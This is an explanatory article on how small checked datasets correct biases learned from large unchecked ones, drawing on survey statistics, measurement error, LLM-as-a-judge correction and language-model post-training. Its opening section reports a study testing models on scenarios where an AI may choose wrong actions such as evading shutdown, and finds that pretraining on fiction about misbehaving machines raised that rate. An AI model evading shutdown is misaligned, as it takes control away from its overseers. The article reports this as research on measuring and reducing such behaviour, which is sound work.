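# How far a small trusted dataset can correct behavior learned from vast untrusted data

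## What is trusted data, and what is it meant to correct?

In statistics and machine learning, trusted data is a set of examples that someone has checked and treats as correct. It is usually small, because checking costs money, and it usually accompanies a much larger set of untrusted data that nobody has checked. Statisticians use the small set to correct estimates computed from the large one. Developers of language models use it for a different problem, which is changing what a model has already learned from the large one.

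*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairly clean example. The team trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The plainest model first learned to predict 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, then another 50 billion tokens of longer and better material. The correction used 2.15 million example conversations, roughly 150,000 of them about safety, followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, 26,000 of them about safety. The test consisted of 2,671 questions that put an AI in a delicate situation and offered it two courses of action, one of which its developers would consider wrong, such as evading shutdown. The misalignment rate, which is the share of wrong choices, was 45% before the correction and between 34% and 41% after it, depending on the short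 instruction that came before the question.

Random guessing would score 50% on this test, so the uncorrected model was close to indifferent between the right and wrong actions. Training on two million conversations moved it only part of the way toward the right ones. The conversations came to about 4 billion tokens, roughly 1/140 the size of the text used to train the model before them. If the safety conversations were of average length, they were about 1/2,000 the size of that text. More safety examples of the same sort might still have done very little, because they mostly dealt with misuse (toxic content, dangerous requests from users), while the test questions dealt with the AI's own conduct.

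### Random and systematic error

How much a correction can achieve depends on the kind of error. Suppose a forum pays hurried reviewers to label comments so that it can estimate what share is abusive. Some of their mistakes are random, falling in either direction, and these average out as the number of labels grows. But if the reviewers also tend to mistake sarcasm for abuse, they may report 13% when the true share is 10%. This is systematic error, and more labels from the same reviewers won't remove it. Chance moves the result by about a third of a percentage point with 10,000 labels and by about a thirtieth with a million, so the extra labels make the forum more confident in the same wrong estimate of 13%.

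The bias of an estimate is the gap between its long-run average and the true value. Its variance is the average squared distance of the estimate from that long-run average. The million labels give an estimate with high bias and low variance, while a small checked set gives one with no bias but high variance. An estimate from 500 comments, picked at random and labeled properly, typically misses the true 10% by about 1.3 points, which is less than half the error of the estimate from the million labels.

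Language models learn from data with both random and systematic errors. Typos and mangled dates on the web are mostly random, but popular misconceptions and habits that run through the whole corpus push a model in a consistent direction. Tice and colleagues trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same amount of text, filtered with a blocklist meant to remove discussion of AI and fiction about sinister non-human minds. The blocklist removed 9.3% of the pretraining data. Before any correction, the filtered model's misalignment rate was 31%, against 45% for the model trained on the full corpus. Each model was trained only once, so chance may explain some of the gap, but the most likely explanation is that writing about AI tends to depict machines misbehaving and the model learned this tendency. More text of the same kind would presumably have strengthened it.

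### What "trusted" promises

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) formalizes the problem of combining a small verified dataset with a large untrusted one. A learner receives *n* data points. An unknown fraction α of them comes from the distribution of interest, and the rest may be biased, arbitrary or planted by an adversary. The learner also receives *k* points verified to come from that distribution, with *k* far smaller than *n*. The question is how much the *k* verified points help the learner extract information from the other *n*. Part of the motive was economic, since the same budget can often buy either a small accurate dataset or a large, less reliable one.

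"Verified" here implies both that the data points are correct and that they are a representative sample of the cases the learner is meant to handle. In practice, both are seldom true. "Trusted" should refer only to correctness, and only approximately, because checkers make mistakes too. The second property depends on coverage, the extent to which the trusted data contains the kinds of situations in which people will use the model. The safety conversations in the example above may have been good and still covered the situations in the test poorly.

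### The stages of training, and their sizes

Few developers publish enough to show how large their trusted and untrusted datasets are. The Allen Institute for AI does, and its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every dataset behind a family of open models.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. In Olmo 3, 76% of that text is web pages, and most of the rest is academic papers and code. Midtraining is a shorter stage that uses the same prediction task on selected or synthetic documents, which in Olmo 3 emphasize mathematics, code and question answering. Further training on long documents teaches the model to handle long inputs. The result is called a base model, which continues text well but does not yet behave much like an assistant.

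Post-training is the training that comes after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the answers that score above average more likely.

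For the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for ordinary chat, the quantities are these:

| Stage | Amount of data | How many times larger pretraining is |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | 1 |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | 59 |
| Long documents | 50 billion tokens | 119 |
| Fine-tuning on worked reasoning | 2.27 million examples, 45.4 billion tokens | 131 |
| Fine-tuning for chat | 2.15 million examples, 3.4 billion tokens | about 1,700 |
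| Preference training | 260,000 pairs | |
| Reinforcement learning | 172,000 prompts | |

Whether the trusted data is "thousands of times smaller" therefore depends on what one counts. The chat demonstrations are about 1,700 times smaller than the pretraining text. But the chat model was built from a model already trained on the reasoning examples, and with those included the trusted data is only about 120 times smaller. Counting only the safety material makes the ratio larger again. Ettinger and colleagues count about 110,000 safety prompts among the 2.15 million chat demonstrations and about 27,000 among the preference pairs. Tice and colleagues, who borrowed the mixture, put the number in the chat demonstrations at 150,000. The reinforcement learning prompts have no safety category.

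Other open models have similar proportions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 8 trillion pretraining tokens for SmolLM3, with 3.2 trillion in the middle stages and 37.5 billion distinct tokens in post-training. At four bytes a token, that is 32 terabytes of pretraining text and 150 gigabytes of post-training data. The sequence of stages is still standard, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) documents nearly the same one for a newer model. The middle stages vary most in size. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts typical midtraining at 100 to 500 billion tokens, and *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a run at the top of that range. Models therefore now receive a good deal of selected data before post-training.

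Much of this data has been checked only in a loose sense. Other language models wrote most of the answers in Olmo 3's demonstrations, and automatic filters selected which to keep. For one large set of programming problems, a model called QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 solutions to each problem, and the team kept those that passed test cases written by a different model. Running the tests is a real check, but it doesn't require a person to read the solutions. The pretraining text is also filtered. Ettinger and colleagues cut 252.6 billion web documents to 9.7 billion by removing spam, duplicates, documents in other languages and pages of the wrong length. They also scored the remaining documents for quality. None of these steps establishes whether a document is true, or whether it shows conduct that anyone would want a model to copy.

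### Three different tasks

People use trusted data for three purposes, and the forum with its hurried reviewers can illustrate all of them.

One use of trusted data is to correct an estimate. The forum rechecks 500 of its million labeled comments, finds that the reviewers overstate the rate of abuse by about three percentage points, and subtracts three points from its overall estimate. None of the old error has to remain, because the estimate is just a number that the forum can replace.

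Trusted data can also be used to correct the untrusted data before training a new model on it. Suppose the forum wants a program that flags abuse automatically. It uses the rechecked comments to learn how the labels go wrong, corrects the doubtful labels or gives them less weight, and trains a new classifier on the result. This is harder because the corrections have to be right for individual comments, not just on average, but the new classifier has no earlier training to undo. The filtered model that Tice and colleagues trained is roughly an example of this approach, with a blocklist in place of the trusted examples.

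The remaining task is to change a model that has already learned the error. In the forum's case, the classifier mistakes sarcasm for abuse, and the forum trains it a little further on the 500 good examples. Post-training a language model is mostly a task of this kind. Developers prefer it to starting over largely because it takes less time and computing. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 took about 47 days to train through its base stages, on up to 1,024 processors, and about 9 more for post-training. Few developers will repeat the 47 days for each fault they find. Even if they did, web text has no labels to correct, and the fault may lie in a tendency spread thinly over millions of documents that are each unobjectionable.

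Most of the exact theory concerns the first two tasks. Charikar and colleagues' guarantees, for example, are about recovering an average or fitting a model's parameters with the untrusted data at hand, and their method finds and removes the data points that distort the answer. Those points can't be removed from a model that has finished pretraining. What the model learned from them is mixed with everything else in its weights, and further training can change it only through the errors the model still makes on the trusted examples.

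A model with two weights shows why that matters. Let its output be $ax_1 + bx_2$, where $x_1$ is a feature that should count and $x_2$ is one that should not. The correct weights are $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, but the model has learned $a = 1$ and $b = 1$ from untrusted data. Suppose both features are present in every trusted example, so that $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, and the correct output is 1. The model outputs 2. Gradient descent adjusts each weight in proportion to its feature's value, and since the two values are equal, both weights fall by the same amount until $a = b = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The output is then correct on every trusted example, so the weights stop changing.

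Given $x_2$ alone, the model outputs ½ where the right answer is 0, so half the old error remains. Given $x_1$ alone, it outputs ½ where the right answer is 1, an error it did not make before. Ten thousand more trusted examples of the same kind would not change either result. A model fitted from scratch to correct data in which the features sometimes appear separately would have found the right weights.

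Real post-training has similar stopping points. In supervised fine-tuning, a token pushes the model's output less as the model learns to predict it. At a probability of 99%, the push is about a hundredth of its maximum. In the usual form of preference training, the push fades as the gap between the better and the worse answer widens. Ettinger and colleagues use a kind of reinforcement learning in which the push depends on how far an answer's score is above or below its group's average. A group whose answers all earn the same score contributes nothing, and the researchers discard it. This happens when every answer succeeds, but also when every answer shows the old fault and earns the same low score, because the group then has no better answer to reinforce.

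Developers also tend to stop before they reach that point. Ettinger and colleagues limited fine-tuning to two passes over the data to avoid overfitting, and found that preference training beyond a certain amount made the model worse. At the batch sizes they report, the 7-billion-weight model received about 1.4 million updates in pretraining, roughly 3,400 in fine-tuning for chat, and roughly 2,000 in preference training. The peak step size in preference training was also 300 times smaller than in pretraining.

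None of this proves that the old behavior remains. A large network uses the same internal features for many tasks, so a change made for one prompt can spread to very different prompts, which a model with two separate weights cannot reproduce. But a model can score well on the trusted examples even if the correction is shallow and leaves the old behavior easy to restore or still active in other situations. The statistics of estimation can also overstate how many trusted examples are needed. A pretrained model is often already capable of the wanted behavior, and the trusted examples then only have to get the model to use it. This is called elicitation, as opposed to teaching something new, and it may take far fewer examples than measuring a three-point bias in a pile of comments.

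## How much trusted data does it take to correct a biased estimate?

Of all the uses of trusted data, correcting an estimate is the one for which statistics gives the most exact answers. The number of trusted examples needed depends on the desired precision and on how closely the untrusted data follows the truth. The amount of untrusted data hardly matters, because even an enormous biased sample can hold very little information about the quantity being estimated.

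### What a large biased sample is worth

Consider a poll in which every answer is truthful, but people decide for themselves whether to take part. The population has $N$ members, $n$ of them answer, and the pollster uses their average $\bar{Y}_n$ as an estimate of the population average $\bar{Y}_N$. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed in 2018 that the error is exactly

$$\bar{Y}_n-\bar{Y}_N=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\times\sigma .$$

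Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the quantity $Y$ in the population, and the data defect correlation $\rho$ is the correlation across the population between $Y$ and being in the sample. To derive the identity, let $R$ be 1 for people who answer and 0 for everyone else. The covariance of $R$ and $Y$ across the population is $n/N$ times the error. It is also the product of $\rho$, $\sigma$ and the standard deviation of $R$, which is $\sqrt{n(N-n)}/N$. Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by $n/N$ gives the identity.

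The middle factor depends on the share of the population that answers, not on the number of people who answer. A random sample can be accurate even when it is a tiny share of the population, because random selection keeps $\rho$ near zero, typically around $1/\sqrt{N}$. Nothing guarantees that $\rho$ will be this small when people volunteer.

Craiu, Gong and Meng (2022), in *Six Statistical Senses*, apply the identity to surveys from the 2016 US presidential election. The surveys reached about 2.3 million potential voters, roughly 1% of those eligible, and $\rho$ for voting for Trump was about −0.005. That looks negligible, but it is some 75 times what chance would produce in a population of that size. Multiplied by $\sqrt{99}$ and by a standard deviation of about 0.5, it makes an error of 2.5 percentage points, which is also the typical error of a simple random sample of 400 people. The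 general formula for this effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{n}{N-n}\times\frac{1}{\rho^2}.$$

With the same $\rho$, a sample ten times as large (23 million people) would still be worth only about 4,400 random respondents.

Computing $\rho$ requires the true average, which is usually unknown. The American vaccination campaign of 2021 was an exception, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) kept a count of doses given. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with that count. By mid-May, a survey run through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, overestimated first-dose uptake among adults by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses a wave, overestimated it by 14 points. An Axios-Ipsos panel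 of about 1,000 people, recruited from a random sample of postal addresses, was off by about 4 points, and its margin of error covered the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April, a random sample of fewer than 10 people would have estimated national uptake about as well as the Facebook survey did.

The usual remedy is to give more weight to the kinds of people a sample has too few of. A small random sample can help, and *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to use one. An analyst can use it to estimate how likely each kind of person is to join the large sample, then weight the answers accordingly. Or the analyst can model how the outcome depends on people's characteristics and predict it for those who are missing. Both methods fail if the people who join differ from others of the same age, education and so on.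 Household Pulse weighted its answers by education and race and was still 14 points off, an error that could be measured only by comparison with the true figure.

The survey's designers, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), replied in *Big data, big problems*. They accept that the Facebook survey overstated vaccination, but point out that they built it to detect local changes quickly, and that a roughly constant bias does little harm for that purpose. On March 27, close to its worst date, the survey ranked the states by vaccination rate about as well as a random sample of nearly 4,000 people would have. By summer it did as well as one of 15,000 to 20,000. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, later confirmed the point with the same survey. Its median effective sample size was 15 for estimating the level of vaccination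 and about 10,000 for estimating the change from one week to the next.

This defense is fair for weekly changes, where the median error was only 0.7 points. But small errors in the same direction add up. The survey's overestimate grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so anyone using it to judge the whole campaign would have got the trend wrong too.

Reinhart and Tibshirani's other objection, that Meng's identity assumes each recorded answer is correct, is more important for labeled data. If an intimidating interviewer got everyone in a perfectly random sample to claim to be vaccinated, the estimate would be badly wrong. The forum with the hurried reviewers has the same problem. It has a label for every comment, so nothing is missing, but many of the labels are wrong.

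### When the recorded values are wrong

Statisticians sort measurement errors by what they depend on. Classical error is random scatter around the true value. Systematic error, in the narrow sense used in this literature, depends on the true value, as when a device reads 5% too high. Differential error also depends on something else in the analysis, such as which treatment a patient received.

*Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials* (Nab, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) simulated several kinds of measurement error in a trial of iron supplements in pregnancy. The supplements raise hemoglobin by 6.9 grams per liter, and with perfect measurements the simulated trial misses this effect about 20% of the time. Classical error leaves the average estimate at 6.9 but raises the chance of missing the effect to 38%, which a larger trial would fix. When every reading is also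 5% too high on average, the estimate becomes 7.2. When only the treated patients' readings are inflated, the estimate rises to 13.3, because hemoglobin is around 127 in that group and 5% of it is more than 6 grams, nearly as much as the real effect. If the supplements did nothing, a trial with this error would still show an effect 48% of the time.

The correction requires a calibration sample, in which researchers measure the same people with both the faulty method and the accurate one. They fit a line relating the faulty reading to the true one and use it to correct the trial's result. If the faulty readings rise by 1.05 for each true gram, they divide the estimated effect by 1.05. If the error differs between treatment groups, they need a separate line for each group, so the calibration sample has to include people from both.

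Even classical error biases the estimated slope when it affects an explanatory variable. Suppose that blood pressure rises by one unit for each extra gram of salt a person eats per day, and that researchers measure salt with a questionnaire whose random error varies as much as true intake does. Some people who report very high intake do so by chance, and their true intake is closer to average. Their blood pressure is therefore lower than their reported intake would suggest, and the fitted slope is ½ instead of 1. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* explains that this shrinkage, called attenuation, multiplies the slope by the reliability ratio, which is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the measured ones. Surveying more people would average out the random error in an estimate of mean intake, but it would only make the slope estimate of ½ more precise.

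Regression calibration corrects this bias with a small trusted sample. Researchers take a better measurement for some participants, fit a line that predicts it from the questionnaire, and replace everyone's reported intake with the prediction. Someone who reports 2 grams above the mean gets a value 1 gram above it, and the slope returns to 1. The new values are still wrong for individuals, but the true intakes scatter evenly around each assigned value. In a simple linear regression, this kind of error, called Berkson error, causes no bias. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* reports that regression calibration is the most popular correction in nutritional research, but cautions that it needs a roughly linear relation between the two measurements and that the reference measurement, often itself a person's recollection of what they ate,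 may be imperfect.

Yes-or-no labels cannot have classical error, because the direction of a mistake depends on the true value. A true 0 can only be mislabeled as 1, and a true 1 only as 0. These mistakes rarely cancel, so errors that look like carelessness in individual cases usually bias the total.

### Correcting a rate

Give the forum somewhat worse reviewers than before. The true rate of abuse is again 10%. The reviewers flag 80% of the abusive comments, which is their sensitivity, and correctly pass 90% of the harmless ones, which is their specificity. Among 1,000 comments the results are:

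| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The reviewers flag 17% of comments, and more than half of the flags are wrong. There are 90 mistaken flags and 80 correct ones because the comments that should not be flagged outnumber those that should by nine to one.

In this example, 19 trusted labels give a lower mean squared error than unlimited untrusted labels. With unlimited untrusted labels, the error is always 7 points, so the mean squared error is $0.07^2=0.0049$. An estimate from $m$ randomly chosen, correctly labeled comments has no bias and a variance of $0.1\times0.9/m=0.09/m$, which is below 0.0049 once $m$ reaches 19. An estimate from 19 comments is still poor, because its typical error is nearly 7 points and about one such sample in seven would contain no abusive comments.

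The number of trusted labels needed to beat untrusted ones is inversely proportional to the square of the untrusted labels' bias. It takes about 100 trusted labels to match untrusted labels with a bias of 3 points, and 900 to match those with a bias of 1 point. A small trusted set therefore easily outperforms heavily biased labels but may do worse than labels with little bias.

If the forum knows its reviewers' sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the 17% directly. Write $\theta$ for the true rate, $p$ for the flagged share, $q_1$ for sensitivity and $q_0$ for specificity. Then

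$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0),$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which dates from 1978 and which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}=\frac{0.17+0.9-1}{0.9+0.8-1}=\frac{0.07}{0.7}=10\%.$$

The denominator, called Youden's $J$, is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a small $J$ magnifies every error in the numerator. With more than two classes, a table of probabilities called the noise transition matrix replaces the two error rates.

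The formula is attractive because it can use error rates measured on other data. If reviewers make mistakes at the same rates on every forum, one validation sample with both reviewer and trusted labels can serve for all of them, even where abuse is much more or less common. But a small change in the error rates can leave a large error in the corrected estimate. Suppose that on a second forum, where 10% of comments are also abusive, specificity is 0.85 instead of 0.9. The reviewers then flag 21.5% of comments, and the formula with the old error rates returns 16.4%. The 5-point drop in specificity has produced a 6.4-point error, nearly as large as the bias the formula removed on the first forum.

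Developers now face this problem whenever they use one language model to grade another's answers ("LLM as a judge"). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the Rogan-Gladen formula for such grades, and researchers have begun to use it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured an automatic classifier's sensitivity as 61 out of 70 and its specificity as 91 out of 94, then used these to correct rates computed over up to 65,704 pairs of items. The calibration set had no pairs in which both items came from human reviewers. The study still applied the measured error rates to those pairs, calling this "a plausible but untested assumption".

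Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the assumption on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Two judges graded two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores using the error rates from one model, the corrected scores ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. In simulations with a similarly weak judge, a large enough gap in $J$ between the two models made the corrected comparison worse than the uncorrected one. A constant bias cancels in a comparison, as it did in the weekly vaccination changes, but this bias depended on which model was being graded. As in the iron trial, the remedy for such differential error is to collect trusted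 labels for both groups.

### Combining cheap and trusted labels

Another method needs no assumption about how the errors arise. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. Let $Y$ be the trusted label of a comment and $f$ its cheap label. The true average can always be split into two parts:

$$E[Y]=E[f]+E[Y-f].$$

The forum estimates $E[f]$ from its vast untrusted set and $E[Y-f]$, the average residual, from the validation sample. In the example these are 17% and −7%, which sum to 10%. The estimate is unbiased however the reviewers err, as long as the validation sample is a random draw from the comments in question. (Random choice is not always the best choice of cases to check, which is a subject of its own.) With $n$ untrusted and $m$ trusted labels, the variance is

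$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{n}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)}{m}.$$

With a million untrusted labels, the left-hand term is negligible, so the precision depends on how much the residual varies. The residual is −1 for the 9% of comments reviewers wrongly flag, +1 for the 2% they miss, and 0 for the rest. Its mean is −0.07, so its variance is $0.11-0.07^2=0.105$.

This is larger than the variance of $Y$ itself, which is only 0.09, so the forum would get a better estimate by ignoring the million untrusted labels and averaging the trusted ones. The reviewers are wrong about 11% of comments, whereas someone who never flagged anything would be wrong about only 10%, so taking each flag at face value adds more noise than it removes.

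The solution is to count each flag for less. The tuned version of the method starts from the trusted average and adjusts it:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar{Y}+\lambda\,(\bar{F}-\bar{f}).$$

$\bar{Y}$ is the average trusted label, $\bar{f}$ is the average cheap label on the same $m$ comments, and $\bar{F}$ is the average cheap label over the large set. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the untuned method, and setting $\lambda=0$ uses the trusted labels alone. Suppose that 11% of the checked comments are abusive, and that reviewers had flagged 19% of the checked comments but 17% of comments across the forum. The sample probably contains slightly more abuse than the forum as a whole, so the estimate should be adjusted below 11%.

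To find how far, take $n$ as very large. The variance is then

$$\frac{1}{m}\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y)-2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)+\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)\right],$$

which is smallest at $\lambda=\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)/\mathrm{Var}(f)$. For the forum this is $0.063/0.141$, or about 0.45. The number has a simple meaning. Of the comments that reviewers flag, 47% are abusive, and of those they pass, 2.4% are. The difference is 0.45, so a flag is worth a little less than half an abusive comment. The sample with 11% abusive and 19% flagged comments gives an estimate of $0.11+0.45\times(0.17-0.19)$, or 10.1%.

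Putting the best $\lambda$ back into the variance gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)\,(1-R^2)}{m},\qquad R^2=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

$R^2$ is the squared correlation between the untrusted and the trusted labels. In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, Chen, Guo and Li (2026) give a rule for planning studies: using untrusted labels reduces the number of trusted labels needed by a fraction of roughly $R^2$. A study needs about half as many trusted labels if $R^2$ is 0.5, and about a tenth as many if it is 0.9. The forum's $R^2$ is 0.31, so it needs about 31% fewer.

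The table compares the methods when cheap labels are unlimited. "Typical error" is the standard deviation of the estimate around the true 10%.

| Method | Variance × number of trusted labels | Typical error with 500 trusted labels | Trusted labels for a typical error of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels alone | 0.090 | 1.3 points | 900 |
| Prediction-powered, untuned | 0.105 | 1.4 points | about 1,050 |
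| Prediction-powered, tuned | 0.062 | 1.1 points | about 620 |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates estimated from the trusted labels | 0.198 | 2.0 points | about 1,980 |

The Rogan-Gladen formula does badly here because it uses the checked comments only to learn the reviewers' error rates, ignores how many of them were actually abusive, and divides by $J$. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the formula has higher variance in large samples than even the untuned method, unless the cheap labels are perfect. They also show that the tuned method is the best possible for yes-or-no labels. The formula is still useful when the validation sample comes from a place with a different rate of abuse, because the sample's own average would then be misleading.

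Chen, Lu and colleagues also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. They took three pairs of models with between 414 and 494 votes each, treated a random tenth of the votes as trusted, and had two language models judge the same answers. The raw judgments were sometimes so biased that their 90% intervals never contained the true win rate in 1,000 repetitions. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them nearly uninformative. The tuned intervals had about the right coverage and were 27 to 30 points wide. The textbook formula gives intervals about 24 to 26 points wide using the 41 to 49 trusted human votes alone. These judges were weak, with a $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46, and seem not to have reduced the number of human votes needed.

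The savings also depend on how common the counted item is. If half of all comments were abusive, reviewers with the same sensitivity and specificity would have an $R^2$ of 0.49. If 1% were abusive, it would be 0.05. The forum would need about 2,500 trusted labels to estimate a 1% rate with a typical error of 0.2 percentage points, and the cheap labels would save it only about 130 of them. Cheap labels therefore save little when measuring rare failures, where collecting enough trusted labels is most expensive because so few of them are positive.

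Collecting more cheap labels does not help much. With $n$ cheap labels and $m$ trusted ones, the exact saving is $R^2$ multiplied by $n/(n+m)$, so ten cheap labels for each trusted one give ten elevenths of the saving that an infinite number would. The forum therefore needs about the same number of trusted labels for a given precision whether it has a hundred thousand comments or a billion.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, studied how automatic scores can reduce the number of human ratings needed to compare machine translation systems. If two systems translate the same sentences, the share of human ratings saved is roughly the squared correlation between the difference in human scores and the difference in automatic scores. A metric can therefore track quality well in general but save few ratings when two systems are hard to tell apart. A metric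 that tends to score the worse translation higher also saves ratings, because the tuning gives it a negative weight.

### When the judge is no better than the model it grades

The forum labels came from people who were less accurate than the experts checking them. With language models, the untrusted labels often come from another model, and for a newly released model there may be no better model to judge it. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) works out how much a judge can reduce the number of trusted labels needed in this situation.

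An uncorrected judge can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose the judge's answers serve as the answer key, and every model under test gets right everything the judge does, plus some more. Each model then loses a point exactly where it is right and the judge is wrong. Better models lose more points this way, so the ranking is completely reversed. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, but Dorner and colleagues still got a badly scrambled ranking when they used Llama 3 70B to judge the top ten models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which the judge is 79% accurate.

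Trusted labels can remove this bias. The main theorem limits how many of them the judge's verdicts can replace. Let $b$ be the share of answers that are correct, and let the agreement be the share on which the judge's verdict matches the truth. If the agreement is at least one half but no higher than $b$, then $R^2$ is at most 0.5. Dorner and colleagues also prove that no unbiased method can do better than the tuned one with this kind of data. Such a judge can therefore at most halve the number of trusted labels needed, however many verdicts it supplies.

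For a judge that does better than chance, counting mistakes shows why. Suppose the comments in the earlier table are a chatbot's answers, "abusive" means that an answer is a failure, and the reviewers are the judge. The chatbot succeeds 90% of the time and the judge is right 89% of the time, so the theorem applies. Per 1,000 answers, the judge makes 110 mistakes and the chatbot makes 100. Both totals include the 20 failures the judge missed. Without them, the judge's 90 false alarms outnumber the 80 failures it caught, so more than half of its verdicts of failure are wrong. In general, a judge that makes at least as many mistakes as the model must be wrong in at least half of its verdicts of failure.

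Let $r$ be the share of those verdicts that are right and $t$ the share of real failures the judge catches. Let $u$ be the true failure rate and $v$ the rate at which the judge declares failures. Then

$$R^2=\frac{r-u}{1-u}\times\frac{t-v}{1-v}\le r\times t\le\tfrac12 .$$

In the example, $r$ is 0.47 and $t$ is 0.8, which again gives 0.31. The judge makes each trusted label worth about 1.45 labels, short of the limit of 2. That value would approach 2 only if failures were rare and the judge caught every one, with only one false alarm per failure.

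A judge can agree with the truth on most answers and still provide no useful information. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and a judge ignores the answers and fails a random 5% of them, the judge agrees with the truth on 90.5% of answers. Its pass rate even matches the chatbot's success rate. But its verdicts contain no information about which answers are wrong, and an analyst who did not already know the success rate would learn nothing from them.

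In experiments, the savings were mostly below the limit. On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found that adding judges' verdicts made each trusted label worth less than two labels in all but one case, in which leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. This held even when the judge was clearly stronger than the model it graded, as with GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare two chatbots' answers to the same prompt, GPT-4's verdicts nearly doubled the value of expert labels for some models, but never fully doubled it. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as judge, each trusted label was then worth slightly more than two for a model 5% less accurate than the judge, but still less than two for a stronger model. All of these models are now old, but the theorem does not depend on which models are used.

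The limit of 2 assumes that the trusted cases are drawn at random. An analyst who first sorts the prompts into groups and samples each group separately might gain more, although in Dorner and colleagues' tests this rarely saved more than half of the labels either. The limit also assumes that the judge is no better than the model, and a better judge could raise it further. If the judge makes only a fraction $\epsilon$ as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to $2/\epsilon$, so a judge with a tenth of the model's errors could make each trusted label worth up to 20. Such a judge is realistic for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where there is enough data to train a specialized grader.

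## Which cases should be checked, and what if the checks contain errors?

The corrections described so far work best when the trusted cases are drawn at random from the population and their labels are right. An analyst can relax both conditions. A forum can halve the number of checks it needs by choosing cases deliberately, as long as it knows each case's chance of selection. Mistakes in the trusted labels are often tolerable too, except when the checkers make the same mistakes as the people they are checking.

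### Samples from inside and outside the study

An internal validation sample is a subset of the main study, such as some of the forum's own comments that it rechecks. An external sample comes from somewhere else, such as another forum, and analysts use it mainly because it already exists. Using it requires assuming transportability, which means that the relation between the untrusted and trusted measurements is the same in both places.

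The rates at which reviewers flag abusive and harmless comments carry over to new data much better than the share of their flags that are right. The forum's reviewers flag 80% of abusive comments and 10% of harmless ones, and they might well do the same elsewhere. But the share of their flags that are right, 47%, depends on how common abuse is. On a second forum where only 1% of comments are abusive, the same reviewers flag 10.7% of comments, and only 7.5% of those flags are right. An analyst who assumed that 47% of flagged comments and 2.4% of unflagged ones were abusive, as on the first forum, would estimate the rate of abuse at 7.2% instead of 1%.

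Regression calibration predicts the true value from an error-prone measurement, and that relationship can change when the distribution of true values changes. *Improving Transportability of Regression Calibration Under the Main/External Validation Study Design* (Li, Spiegelman and colleagues, 2025) simulated a main study of 10,000 people and an external validation sample of 500, with the measuring instrument erring in the same way in both. When the true values had a 20% lower mean and variance in the validation sample, the calibrated estimate was 8% too high with small measurement errors and 17% too high with large ones. The 95% confidence intervals contained the truth only about half the time. The paper's remedy uses the external sample only to estimate how the instrument distorts true values, and estimates the rest from the main study. This reduced the bias to about 1% or less, although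 the standard error nearly doubled when measurement errors were large.

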